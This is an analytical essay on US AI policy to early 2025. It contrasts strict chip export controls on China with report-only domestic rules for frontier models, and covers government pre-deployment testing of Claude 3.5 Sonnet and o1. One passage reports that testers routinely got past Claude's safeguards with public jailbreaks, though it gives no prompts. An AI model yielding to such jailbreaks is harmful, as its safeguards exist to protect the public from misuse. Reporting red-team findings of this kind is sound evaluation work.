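Companies reported what they had found out about their own models. To examine the models itself, the government needed access, which it obtained by agreement. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of NIST, announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Each memorandum set up a framework for AISI to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. AISI planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. The announcement did not include Google, Meta or Microsoft, which had all agreed to the July 2023 commitments.

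The American and British institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They gave each company their initial findings before the release and published them afterwards, four weeks later for Claude and 13 days later for o1.

The institutes tested both models on biology, hacking and software development, but tested safeguards only for Claude. Some of the tests were ordinary questions with known answers. In others the model worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task in many steps. In these tests, according to the technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the testers' software sent the model a description of the task and the tools. The model produced a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and returned the result. This continued until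 the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

The American hacking test used 40 challenges from public competitions. In each one, the model had to break into a system or crack a code to find hidden text. AISI gave o1 ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency then reviewed records of the attempts. Access to such specialists is one of the better arguments for government testing, because a private company can't easily get help from people who know how foreign intelligence services operate.

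The results below come from two NIST reports, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In each, the institutes compared the new model with several models that were already public.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
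| "Apprentice"-level hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning programs (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

o1 has two figures because two official documents differ. The announcement gives 36 percent for the apprentice-level tasks, while the technical report gives 46 percent, matching the best comparison model.

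These results don't suggest a sudden jump in danger. NIST concluded that o1 was largely comparable to existing models, though it solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had. Many of the differences are too small to mean much. With 40 challenges, the gap between 32.5 and 35 percent is a single challenge, and the standard error on o1's 45 percent is about eight percentage points.

In biology, AISI gave Claude multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research and compared its scores with those of human experts with PhD-level training. Without tools, the model did significantly worse than the experts at everything except reading tables of data, but it did better than them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when AISI connected it to software for analysing those sequences (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The tools also improved o1's performance. These results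 are useful to rule-makers because testing a model by itself can understate what a user with the right software could do.

The most worrying result was that Claude's safeguards failed in most cases when AISI tried publicly known "jailbreaks," which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The British institute could also routinely get past the safeguards. NIST pointed out that this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models, and that developers have other ways to prevent misuse. Neither announcement mentions any change a company made because of the findings.

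The tests of o1 had particular weaknesses because OpenAI supplied an early version of the model. It often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output, which the testers had to work around, and it lacked some of the protections planned for the public version. The institutes acknowledged that a better-tuned version might score higher. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on o1 but left out their results.

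### The memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), a directive to federal agencies that made voluntary testing an official part of national security policy.

The memorandum made the Commerce Department the government's main point of contact with private AI developers, acting through AISI. Within 180 days AISI was to pursue "voluntary preliminary testing" of at least two frontier models before their public release, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). The tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and systems' ability to act autonomously, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. The memorandum assigned nuclear risks to the Department of Energy, which Biden had already told to build tools for assessing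 them.

AISI also had to issue guidance for developers on testing and managing risks, and to develop or recommend benchmarks for abilities such as mathematics, coding and general reasoning. Any agency that tested AI systems for safety had to share its results with AISI within 30 days, according to JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*. Other agencies could still run their own tests, for example before buying a system. AISI's role did not cover AI that the government used for national security.

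All these duties fell on government agencies. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) notes that the instruction to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation". A developer could therefore have refused without breaking any rule. The 180 days ended on 22 April 2025, three months after Biden left office. By then AISI had published its findings on o1, which OpenAI released after the memorandum, but the Claude test had come too early to count as a response to the memorandum.

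### Could the government delay or block a model?

None of these measures gave the government that power. The reporting duty came closest, because a company that wilfully ignored it could face a small criminal penalty, but the duty only required companies to answer the government's questions.

The proposed quarterly system would have given officials more warning of a training run but no way to use that warning to stop it. Developers would not have had to wait after notifying BIS, whereas exporters of some lower-tier chips had to wait 25 days while BIS reviewed a sale. A developer could have emailed BIS on 15 April and started training on 16 April, before BIS sent its detailed questions. It could even have started before notifying BIS at all. If it had no plans in April, made them in May and began training in June, its first notice would not have been due until 15 July.

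In explaining the proposal, BIS said it wanted to know how many American companies could build such models, whether the defence industry could rely on them, and whether the government needed to stimulate their development. BIS expected reports of dangerous capabilities to help the government decide whether to invest in countermeasures and better safeguards, but it did not list halting the model among the possible responses.

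AISI had even less authority. Its agreements provided for access and feedback, and both technical reports include a warning not to treat the results as a sign that a model is safe or appropriate for release. Because AISI did not issue a pass or a fail, it could hardly use its tests to delay a launch.

Officials had some informal influence. A company that released a model despite a serious private warning from AISI would have risked a scandal if anything went wrong, and probably tougher legislation afterwards. That risk might well have made a careful company wait. If the company went ahead anyway, officials would have needed authority under some other law to stop it.

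## How large was the gap?

At the end of 2024, selling an advanced AI chip in China required a licence that the government had said it would normally refuse, while a company that wanted to train the largest AI model yet had to answer a survey. The table applies the six tests to both sets of rules as they stood then.

| Test | Sending advanced AI chips to China | Building large AI models at home |
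|---|---|---|
| Default rule | Forbidden without a licence, with a presumption of denial | Allowed, with a duty to report |
| Power to stop the activity | BIS can refuse the sale, seize the goods and bar the exporter from trading | None over training or release; a court can order a company to answer |
| Size at which the rule applies | One chip, if it is powerful enough | A training run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations a second |
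| Maximum penalties | 20 years in prison and $1 million for each wilful violation, plus large civil fines | One year in prison and $10,000, with no civil fine |
| Legal durability | Rules in force under a permanent statute | An executive order and a single survey; quarterly reporting only proposed |
| Enforcement | Company fines and blacklistings, but large-scale smuggling | No known action against a company for failing to report |

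The default rule and the government's power to stop an activity differed in kind between the chip bans and domestic AI reporting. A longer survey or a heavier fine for ignoring it would not have given BIS any authority over whether a training run went ahead.

Officials did have strong investigative powers. The DPA lets the President subpoena records, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's premises, presumably including data centres. Under ECRA, BIS's agents can also seize goods, make arrests and run undercover investigations.

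The two sets of rules were closest in durability, since the executive branch had written both and could rewrite them. But ECRA has no expiry date, while the DPA's power to demand information depends on Congress renewing the Act, because it lasts only while the Act is in force and for two years afterwards.

### One chip for Shenzhen, 100,000 for Texas

Suppose that in December 2024 a distributor in California receives an order for a single H100 from a robotics company in Shenzhen. The chip's TPP is more than three times the threshold of 4,800, so the distributor needs a licence even if the buyer's plans are harmless.

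BIS shares the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and each makes its own recommendation, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). If they disagree, the case can go up through several committees and finally to the President. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* says BIS has 90 days to decide or to refer the case to the President. The distributor would probably be refused after the wait, because a licence for such a chip was "unlikely to be granted", according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

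Now suppose that a company in Texas wants to install 100,000 H100s. Two large orders listed in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by a research organisation, work out at about $25,000 a chip, so the Texas company would spend about $2.5 billion on chips alone. It needs no permission from BIS to buy them, connect them or train a model on them. It has to report the cluster only if its speed exceeds 10^20 operations a second, and the number of chips this takes depends on how precise the operations are:

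At 16 bits: 10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) = about 101,000 chips

At 8 bits: 10^20 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) = about 50,500 chips

BIS's proposed rule in the Federal Register refers to a cluster's "theoretical maximum" speed for AI training but doesn't specify a bit length. An H100 can train models with 8-bit numbers, so the natural reading is that about 50,500 chips would reach the threshold. The Texas cluster would then be at nearly twice the threshold, but about 1 percent short of it if counted at 16 bits. The executive order, which, unlike the proposed rule, was in force, didn't exclude the inflated speeds that manufacturers quote for models with many zeros. A cautious lawyer could therefore have advised a client to report at about 25,000 chips.

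BIS's export rules already avoided this ambiguity because their performance measure, TPP, adjusts for bit length. A similar adjustment in the domestic proposal would have made it clear which companies had to report.

On any of these readings, the export rules applied to a single H100, while the domestic rules applied only when there were tens of thousands. BIS had 90 days to decide whether one chip could go to Shenzhen. In that time, the company in Texas could have finished three training runs of 10^26 operations, at 29 days each.

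The example shows the gap at its widest. The same distributor could have sold the robotics company an H20 without a licence. The company in Texas also could not have lawfully shipped any of its 100,000 chips to Shenzhen.

### Penalties for a missing report

The gap in maximum sentences, 20 years for export violations against one for domestic reporting violations, is just as wide when the offence on both sides is a missing report. The U.S. Code lists failure to meet the export rules' reporting or record-keeping requirements among the violations of ECRA. An exporter who wilfully withholds a required report therefore faces the same maximum penalties as one who wilfully ships a chip without a licence, so the gap does not simply reflect the difference between smuggling weapons technology and neglecting paperwork.

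Civil fines widen the gap. After an administrative hearing, BIS can fine an exporter up to twice the value of the transaction, without proving that the violation was wilful. For a $120 million order of H100 servers, like one that journalists found in China, the maximum would be $240 million. The DPA's provisions on reports and injunctions include no civil fine, so the government would have had to go to court, either to prosecute a developer or to get an order to comply.

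A $10,000 fine would be 0.0004 percent of the cost of the chips in the Texas example. It would hardly matter to a company that size, but the threat of prison might well worry its executives. Lying to BIS was riskier than staying silent, because a separate federal law punishes false statements to the government with up to five years in prison.

### Cases before January 2025

BIS fined companies that broke export rules. In April 2023 it fined the American hard drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling drives to Huawei without a licence. In November 2024 it fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 for unlicensed shipments to a company linked to China's leading foundry, SMIC. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, told companies in September 2024 to expect more large penalties (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

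Neither fine was for selling AI chips, though. BIS put Chinese chip companies on the Entity List, which cut them off from American suppliers but punished nobody for past smuggling. No one appears to have been publicly prosecuted for smuggling A100s or H100s while Biden was in office. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that China's smuggling of American technology has rarely led to penalties. But investigations are slow, so the lack of cases by January 2025 doesn't mean that officials had ignored the problem.

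On the domestic side, the government appears to have taken no public action against any company for failing to report an AI model after the January 2024 survey. Few companies had received the survey, and Biden's order stayed in force for less than a year after it was sent. BIS could also have settled a dispute over an incomplete answer privately, because the DPA keeps the answers confidential. A prosecution would have been hard to hide, so there probably wasn't one, but that could be because every company complied or because BIS never checked.

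### How many chips did smugglers get through?

Estimates of chip smuggling into China rose quickly. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would get hundreds of controlled AI chips into the country that year, or plausibly a few thousand. For 2024, CNAS put the figure between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI later estimated 169,000 for the same year, with a 90 percent range of 66,000 to 440,000. Some of the increase reflects better evidence, but the incentive to smuggle also grew in October 2023, when BIS stopped the lawful sale of A800s and H800s.

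CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud businesses abroad, buy large batches directly from server makers, and send a portion to China. CNAS gave each unknown, such as the number of these businesses and the size of their orders, a range of plausible values, then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges.

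Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it collected allegations from indictments and news reports, reduced the total to allow for false ones, and then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The last step affects the estimate most. Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggled chips are detected, with a median of 25 percent, which implies four smuggled chips for every one detected.

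At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold in a year. Its ranges for 2024 were 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. It also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers. A simplified version, using the geometric middle of each range, shows where a figure of this size comes from:

75 dealers × 1,560 chips = about 117,000 chips

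117,000 ÷ 0.82 = about 143,000 chips

Epoch AI's full model allows for a few very large dealers, which pushes the total up.

Epoch AI took its ranges for dealers and their sales in 2024 from CNAS, so the similarity of the two estimates is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. These figures include most of Trump's first year back in office, and two countries' customs records rarely match exactly, but a $3.2 billion difference is hard to attribute to ordinary recording mismatches.

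CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considers these figures likely unreliable, and a seller can easily advertise chips it doesn't have. Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that smugglers moved at least tens of thousands of chips in 2024, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the total was closer to 70,000 or 400,000.

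CNAS estimates that smuggled chips made up 1 to 40 percent of the computing power for AI training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of about 10 percent.

### What could Chinese companies get lawfully?

China probably got more American computing power from legal H20 imports than from smuggling. Between the H20's introduction in 2024 and new restrictions in April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI equates these to about 220,000 H100s, since it takes nearly seven H20s to match one H100. Its median estimate for chips smuggled in 2024 is equivalent to 159,000 H100s.

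The periods differ by a few months, and the range for smuggling is wide enough to reverse the order. But the comparison undervalues the H20, because Epoch AI converts chips to a common unit by their arithmetic speed, and the H20's main strength is its memory. Nvidia still did plenty of business in China under the controls. Its revenue there almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, The Wire China reported, even as China's share of its total revenue fell.

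Chinese companies could also rent chips in third countries and use them remotely. This was generally lawful under Biden, even for chips they could not buy, provided that the customer was not on a sanctions list and the work had no forbidden purpose, such as military use. Epoch AI left this computing power out of its estimates, and no reliable public total for it seems to exist. Counts of chips inside China therefore understate the computing power available to Chinese developers by an unknown amount.

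Lawful renting may also have made smuggling harder to spot. A cloud company in Malaysia with many Chinese customers has a legitimate reason to order thousands of H100s, so a smuggler can pose as one to place the same order. To tell them apart, an inspector has to visit the data centre and check that the chips are still there.

### Who was checking?

BIS had few people for that work. GAO found that it had 585 funded positions in the 2024 financial year, including 247 in export enforcement, and that 52 of the 585 were vacant. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, said it had only 150 enforcement agents, according to Nextgov's *Export control agency lacks funding and tech to manage its workload* (2024). Those agents also had to police trade with Russia and all other exports under BIS's control. About 11 officers were stationed overseas, so BIS sometimes flew in agents from the United States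 to inspect goods.

Language was also a problem for BIS, which at one point had only one in-house Mandarin speaker and later had two. *Spreadsheets vs Smugglers*, by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, gives these figures, citing a House Foreign Affairs Committee report.

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2024. Estevez said that funding for its core export work had been essentially flat since 2010 after inflation, while GAO found that its total funding had risen by 52 percent after inflation between 2013 and 2024. Both can be true, because more than half of the positions BIS added in those years went to a new office concerned with foreign technology in American supply chains. Enforcement positions grew by 44 percent, but the office that reviews licences and writes the rules went from 217 positions to 218.

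CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the annual enforcement budget was about $55 million. The shortage continued after Biden left office. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS under Trump, told Congress that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" while asking for 147 percent more money for them (Kessler 2026).

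A small agency has good reason to prefer a simple rule. Estevez told Congress that he could not tell how Chinese buyers would use a chip, because China deliberately mixes civilian and military research. WTTL's *Eztevez Asks Hill for Funds to Meet Workload* reports that he argued a fixed technical limit was easier for companies to follow and for BIS to enforce.

### Are exports and domestic activity comparable?

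The gap may not be specific to AI, since most states control exports more strictly than what their citizens do at home. For example, an American can buy military-grade night-vision goggles in a shop but needs a licence to send them to China, and few people would take this as evidence that US policy on goggles is lax.

This is a fair reason not to read the gap as hypocrisy. Officials could also subpoena a developer in Texas and inspect its premises, which they couldn't do in Shenzhen, so they had less need to forbid things in advance. But the United States doesn't treat every sensitive technology the way it treats goggles. A company needs a federal licence to possess enriched uranium at home as well as to export it. Executive Order 14110 described AI models that could help non-experts build nuclear and biological weapons, but a company needed no licence to develop such a model. The gap was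 normal for a commercial product with military uses, but much less normal for something that the government itself considered potentially catastrophic.

Remote computing allows a closer comparison, because foreigners and Americans do the same thing. Under the cloud rules that Biden's order called for, a large training run by a Chinese company renting H100s in Texas would have required only a report, just like one by an American company that owned them. The export rules were thus strict largely because they controlled the delivery of chips. If nationality had been the deciding factor, Chinese customers would also have needed a licence to rent the chips.

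### Is a leaky ban still strict?

A sceptic could still say that the table exaggerates the gap. If smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in a year and Nvidia lawfully sold more than a million weaker ones, the presumption of denial was much less strict in practice than on paper.

Prices give some idea of how much the controls still mattered. Smuggled chips could cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and buyers don't pay that much extra for something they can easily get elsewhere. But in September 2024 the Financial Times, which CNAS cites, reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. This suggests there was no severe shortage, although weak demand or a glut of older chips could also have kept rents low.

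On Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China in 2024 had the combined computing power of about 159,000 H100s, enough to fill the Texas data centre about one and a half times. They were scattered among many buyers, who lacked the manufacturer's normal support, and a developer can't train one large model on chips that belong to dozens of companies.

If the export rules are discounted for leaks, the domestic rules should also be discounted, since some developers may have given BIS incomplete answers. Even perfect compliance at home would have produced only confidential reports, whereas the chip controls, despite the leaks, made the best chips scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers. The leaks made the gap considerably smaller in practice than in law but did not close it.

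## Why were the two sides built so differently?

On 4 October 2022 the White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a nonbinding white paper on protecting people affected by automated systems. Three days later BIS announced the chip controls. The gap in strictness therefore existed a year before Biden imposed reporting requirements on AI developers.

Officials may have stopped at reporting because they had no legal power to license AI models, because they didn't want that power, or because they expected to lose a political fight over it. More than one of these can be true, but each would leave different evidence. If the law was the only obstacle, officials would have used their existing powers fully and asked Congress for more. If they thought licensing was a mistake, they would have left some powers unused even where they faced no opposition. If the obstacle was political,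 there should be evidence of a tougher plan that officials weakened after companies or members of Congress complained.

### A free hand on exports

ECRA frees BIS from rules that slow most federal agencies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), an agency normally has to propose a rule, take public comments and respond to them, and a company can sue if the result is unreasonable. U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts most export-control work from both the comment process and these lawsuits. BIS could therefore write the October 2022 rule in private and bring it into force almost at once. An exporter could still have challenged the rule in court as unconstitutional, but not as unreasonable under the APA. The President's main procedural duty was to notify two congressional committees of the changes in advance and explain them.

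The exemption is much older than AI policy. U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000) contains a similar one from the Export Administration Act of 1979. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, doubted that BIS's predecessors needed such a broad exemption. It argued that much of their work resembled ordinary licensing, and that the APA already had exceptions for military and foreign affairs. Congress kept the exemption anyway when it passed ECRA in 2018.

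Biden's officials also inherited a tested way to control chips made abroad. In 2019 the first Trump administration put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List, but suppliers kept selling it goods that had never been in the United States. In 2020 the administration closed much of that gap with a foreign direct product rule for Huawei. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. It quotes Chris McGuire, who later worked on the chip controls under Biden, as saying the Huawei rule had shown that "we had the regulatory tools". A former Commerce Department official said Biden's team "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

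### What the Defense Production Act left out

At home, officials had much less flexible legal authority. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets them collect whatever information is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act, and Congress confirmed in 2003 that this includes studies of defence industries. The U.S. Code requires officials to first define the purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. Section 705 does not let them forbid the activity that a company reports.

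The DPA's stronger powers are in Title I, which lets the President put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, points out that Biden relied on the Act's information power in Title VII rather than Title I. Citing the former military appeals judge James Baker, he adds that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

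A court would probably have refused to turn Title I into a permit system for a new technology, even if a bold lawyer had argued that the President could "allocate" computing power only to developers who had a licence. Congress wrote Title I to get goods to the military. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress when the executive branch claims a vast new power. Rozenshtein notes that the court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

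Other laws were no better suited to licensing AI models at home. ECRA covers exports, and a company that trains a model in Texas for American customers isn't exporting anything, although the Trump administration did use the Act against an American model in 2026. The President's emergency economic powers require some foreign interest in the transaction. Biden also couldn't have issued an order without a statute behind it. The Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills that way in 1952, during the Korean War. Congress created the federal licence for enriched uranium, and a compulsory licence for AI models would very probably have needed an act of Congress too.

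The DPA also slowed even modest rules. It generally requires at least 30 days of public comment on a regulation, and BIS allowed 30 for its quarterly reporting proposal. The comment period can't explain the whole delay, though, because BIS published the proposal more than ten months after Biden's order.

### Objections to the reporting duty

Biden's critics said that even asking for reports exceeded his legal authority. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) reports that technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were attacking his use of the DPA in January 2024, just before the first major deadlines. The administration replied that the threat to national security justified using the act.

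At a House hearing that March, Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, argued that the President lacked the legal authority to impose these duties on private companies (Washington Times, 2024). He said the Defense Production Act is about production, and Biden was using it to monitor an entire industry for risks unrelated to production. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, likewise contrasted the Cold War law behind the order's reporting duty with the order's concern about "societal harms", such as discrimination and lost jobs.

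This objection has some force against the order as a whole, but less against section 4.2. An AI model that can find flaws in military software is plausibly relevant to the defence industry studies that section 705 allows, and BIS presented its proposal largely as such a study. The weakest part of the government's case was the demand for all safety test results, because officials learn little about industrial capacity from whether a model would help a terrorist. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* treated the DPA's authority to require the disclosures as an open question. No court appears to have settled it before Trump revoked the order.

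The free-speech objection rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. On this view, a developer makes editorial choices when it selects training data and decides how a model should answer, and requiring it to explain those choices compels speech. Rozenshtein calls it unsettled whether the First Amendment protects such choices, though he is discussing a different demand, that a company retrain its model. In 2024 the Supreme Court recognised some algorithmic selection of content as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

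A California case that opponents could also cite would probably not have helped them against most of the survey. In that case, a federal appeals court ruled in September 2024 that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and similar content. Those reports were public and concerned contested political terms, whereas BIS mostly wanted facts, such as the size of a training run and who held the weights, and had to keep them confidential. Companies routinely give the government facts like these, for instance in tax returns and customs forms.

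The First Amendment made it easier to require licences for exporting chips than for publishing models, whatever officials thought of the risks. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the government couldn't require an export licence to publish the source code of encryption software. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which set that ruling aside, and officials relaxed the rules before it could decide. A developer who wanted to publish model weights could have made a similar argument, but Nvidia would have had little basis for claiming that an H100 chip was speech.

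### "As large of a lead as possible"

Officials also had a strategic reason to treat the two sides differently. On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the chip controls, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan told a technology summit that the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. He said this was no longer enough, and that for certain technologies, "such as advanced logic and memory chips", the country had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

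Sullivan was talking about chips, though people sometimes quote the line as if it were about AI models. His reasoning extends easily to them. A country can widen its lead by slowing its rival or by speeding itself up, and Sullivan wanted to do both. In the same speech he praised the CHIPS Act's $52 billion for the American semiconductor industry and called for more foreign scientists and engineers. Restrictions on Nvidia's sales to China fitted this plan because they were meant to hurt Chinese developers more than American ones. Requiring a licence for American training runs would have worked against the plan, because it would have slowed only the United States, which was ahead.

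Sullivan also cited the sanctions on Russia as proof that export controls could wear an adversary down as well as prevent the spread of technology. He said they had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. Plans for China had earlier influenced those sanctions. According to The Wire China, officials were already planning to use the foreign direct product rule against China when Sullivan asked, at a Christmas party in 2021, why they shouldn't do the same to Russia.

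The phrase "small yard, high fence" comes from a later speech, although Gregory Allen of CSIS has attributed it to the September one. Sullivan said at Georgetown University on 12 October 2022 that think tanks and universities had discussed the concept for years and that "we are now implementing it" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a scholarly article on export controls, explains it as cutting off only advanced technology with military relevance while letting broader trade with China continue. According to former officials, Biden similarly told his staff to "use a scalpel". They recalled that he also told them to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more broadly.

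American policymakers had long argued over whether to damage China's technology at once or keep China dependent on American suppliers, which would preserve American leverage for later. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) read the October rules as a bet that immediate damage would be deep enough to keep China from catching up, however hard it tried. Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100, which was about to enter full production. One former official recalled that Beijing's military exercises after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan that August made the controls politically easier to impose, though the plans were already well under way.

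Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, gives a more military account. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, he compares access to the best chips with having better radar than the enemy. He says that before each major control, his colleagues asked what they wanted to achieve, whether the control was likely to achieve it, whether they could enforce it, what it would cost industry, whether they needed allies, and how China might retaliate. A domestic licence would have done badly on the question of whether it was likely to achieve its aim, because in 2023 nobody had a reliable test for which models were too dangerous to release.

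### Buchanan and the "same people"

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, discussed these policies in an interview on 9 December 2024, six weeks before the administration ended. In the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), his interviewer, Allen, tells him that another speaker thought the national security memorandum read as if it came from a different administration than Biden's AI Bill of Rights and executive order. Buchanan replied that the documents were consistent and "written by the same people".

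Buchanan's answer is weaker evidence about the gap in strictness than it looks, because Allen had asked him to compare the administration's AI policy documents, not to explain why chip exports needed a licence when training an AI model didn't. Buchanan mentioned the chip controls only to point out that they came before ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to wide public attention in November 2022.

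The two sides shared some staff. Before joining the government, Buchanan worked with Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the three co-authored reports calling for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. All three then worked in Biden's White House, where former officials describe Chhabra as a key architect of the export controls. Buchanan named himself, Chhabra and McGuire among the people behind the 2022 decision. But he gave most of the credit for the AI Bill of Rights to Alondra Nelson and her team, and said he hadn't worked on the December 2024 memory controls. The overlap makes it unlikely that the gap arose because one office didn't know what another was doing.

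Buchanan said the administration had tried to take "a light touch" in domestic policy. He said the government had "very little control over what companies put out", and he didn't think that was a bad thing. Unlike nuclear weapons or radar, modern AI had developed without Defense Department funding, so the government understood it less well and had fewer ways to shape it.

He also rejected the idea that safety and speed were opposed. He said early railways had many accidents until companies and the government agreed on standards, after which trains ran faster and more safely. The analogy supports some kind of rules, but it doesn't support a purely voluntary system especially well, because American railway safety came to depend heavily on binding law. In 1893, for example, Congress required railways to fit trains with power brakes and automatic couplers.

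Buchanan had good reason to stress the policy's light touch, because Trump had promised to repeal the executive order and Buchanan was trying to persuade the incoming team to keep parts of it. He might have described the policy differently to an audience that wanted tougher regulation. Still, he didn't suggest that he had wanted a licensing system and failed to get one.

### Lobbyists and Congress

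The chip controls would have been far weaker if companies had got their way. Nvidia lobbied against them and mostly lost. A former senior Commerce official told The Wire China that the company "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have done better by arguing over where to draw it. One person recalled that, before the 2023 revision, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The Defense, State and Energy Departments and the White House rejected the proposal.

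The makers of chipmaking equipment did better. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research hired a well-known Washington lobbyist's firm and sent many letters to Congress and federal agencies. One person who knew of their discussions with the administration said the companies had convinced many officials that "smart, targeted regulations" would work, and had continued to do a great deal of business in China. Lobbying thus affected how strict some of the controls were but did not prevent them.

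Fear of slowing American companies doesn't fully explain the gap either, because the same concern didn't stop the chip bans. The semiconductor industry warned that lost sales in China would leave it with less money for research, and Estevez says he and his colleagues considered this and went ahead. They were willing to hurt American companies if doing so hurt China more, but a domestic licence would have had no such offsetting effect on China.

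Congress treated the two subjects differently. Republicans welcomed the chip controls and asked for more. In 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Republican Michael McCaul, published a review that accused BIS of too often putting individual companies' interests ahead of national security. But the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order. From January 2023, Republicans controlled the House and Democrats controlled the Senate, so a licensing bill would have needed votes from both parties.

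A few members of Congress wanted a licensing law. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a Senate committee that May that he favoured licensing for the most capable models. Congress didn't pass a licensing law, and Biden didn't send it a bill. He may have thought it pointless to ask, but the former officials' accounts give no sign that the White House had a licensing plan and dropped it under pressure.

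### Too weak or too heavy?

The two senators' framework shows what critics who found the domestic duties too weak wanted. Under Biden's rules, a company could report a dangerous test result to BIS and release the model the next day. Only a power to stop the release could close this serious gap. Supporters of stronger action also thought the White House had more power than it was using. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the White House could act on AI through federal grants and contracts, the DPA and emergency powers.

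The best reply is that officials didn't yet know enough to license models sensibly. A licensing office would have had to approve or refuse models on evidence like AISI's findings on o1, which the testers warned against treating as proof of safety. A cautious office would have delayed harmless models, and this would have hurt small companies more than competitors with large legal departments. The public might also have taken approval from a lenient office as a guarantee. This is a good argument for learning more before licensing, but it also implies that the government should eventually have the power to act on what it learns.

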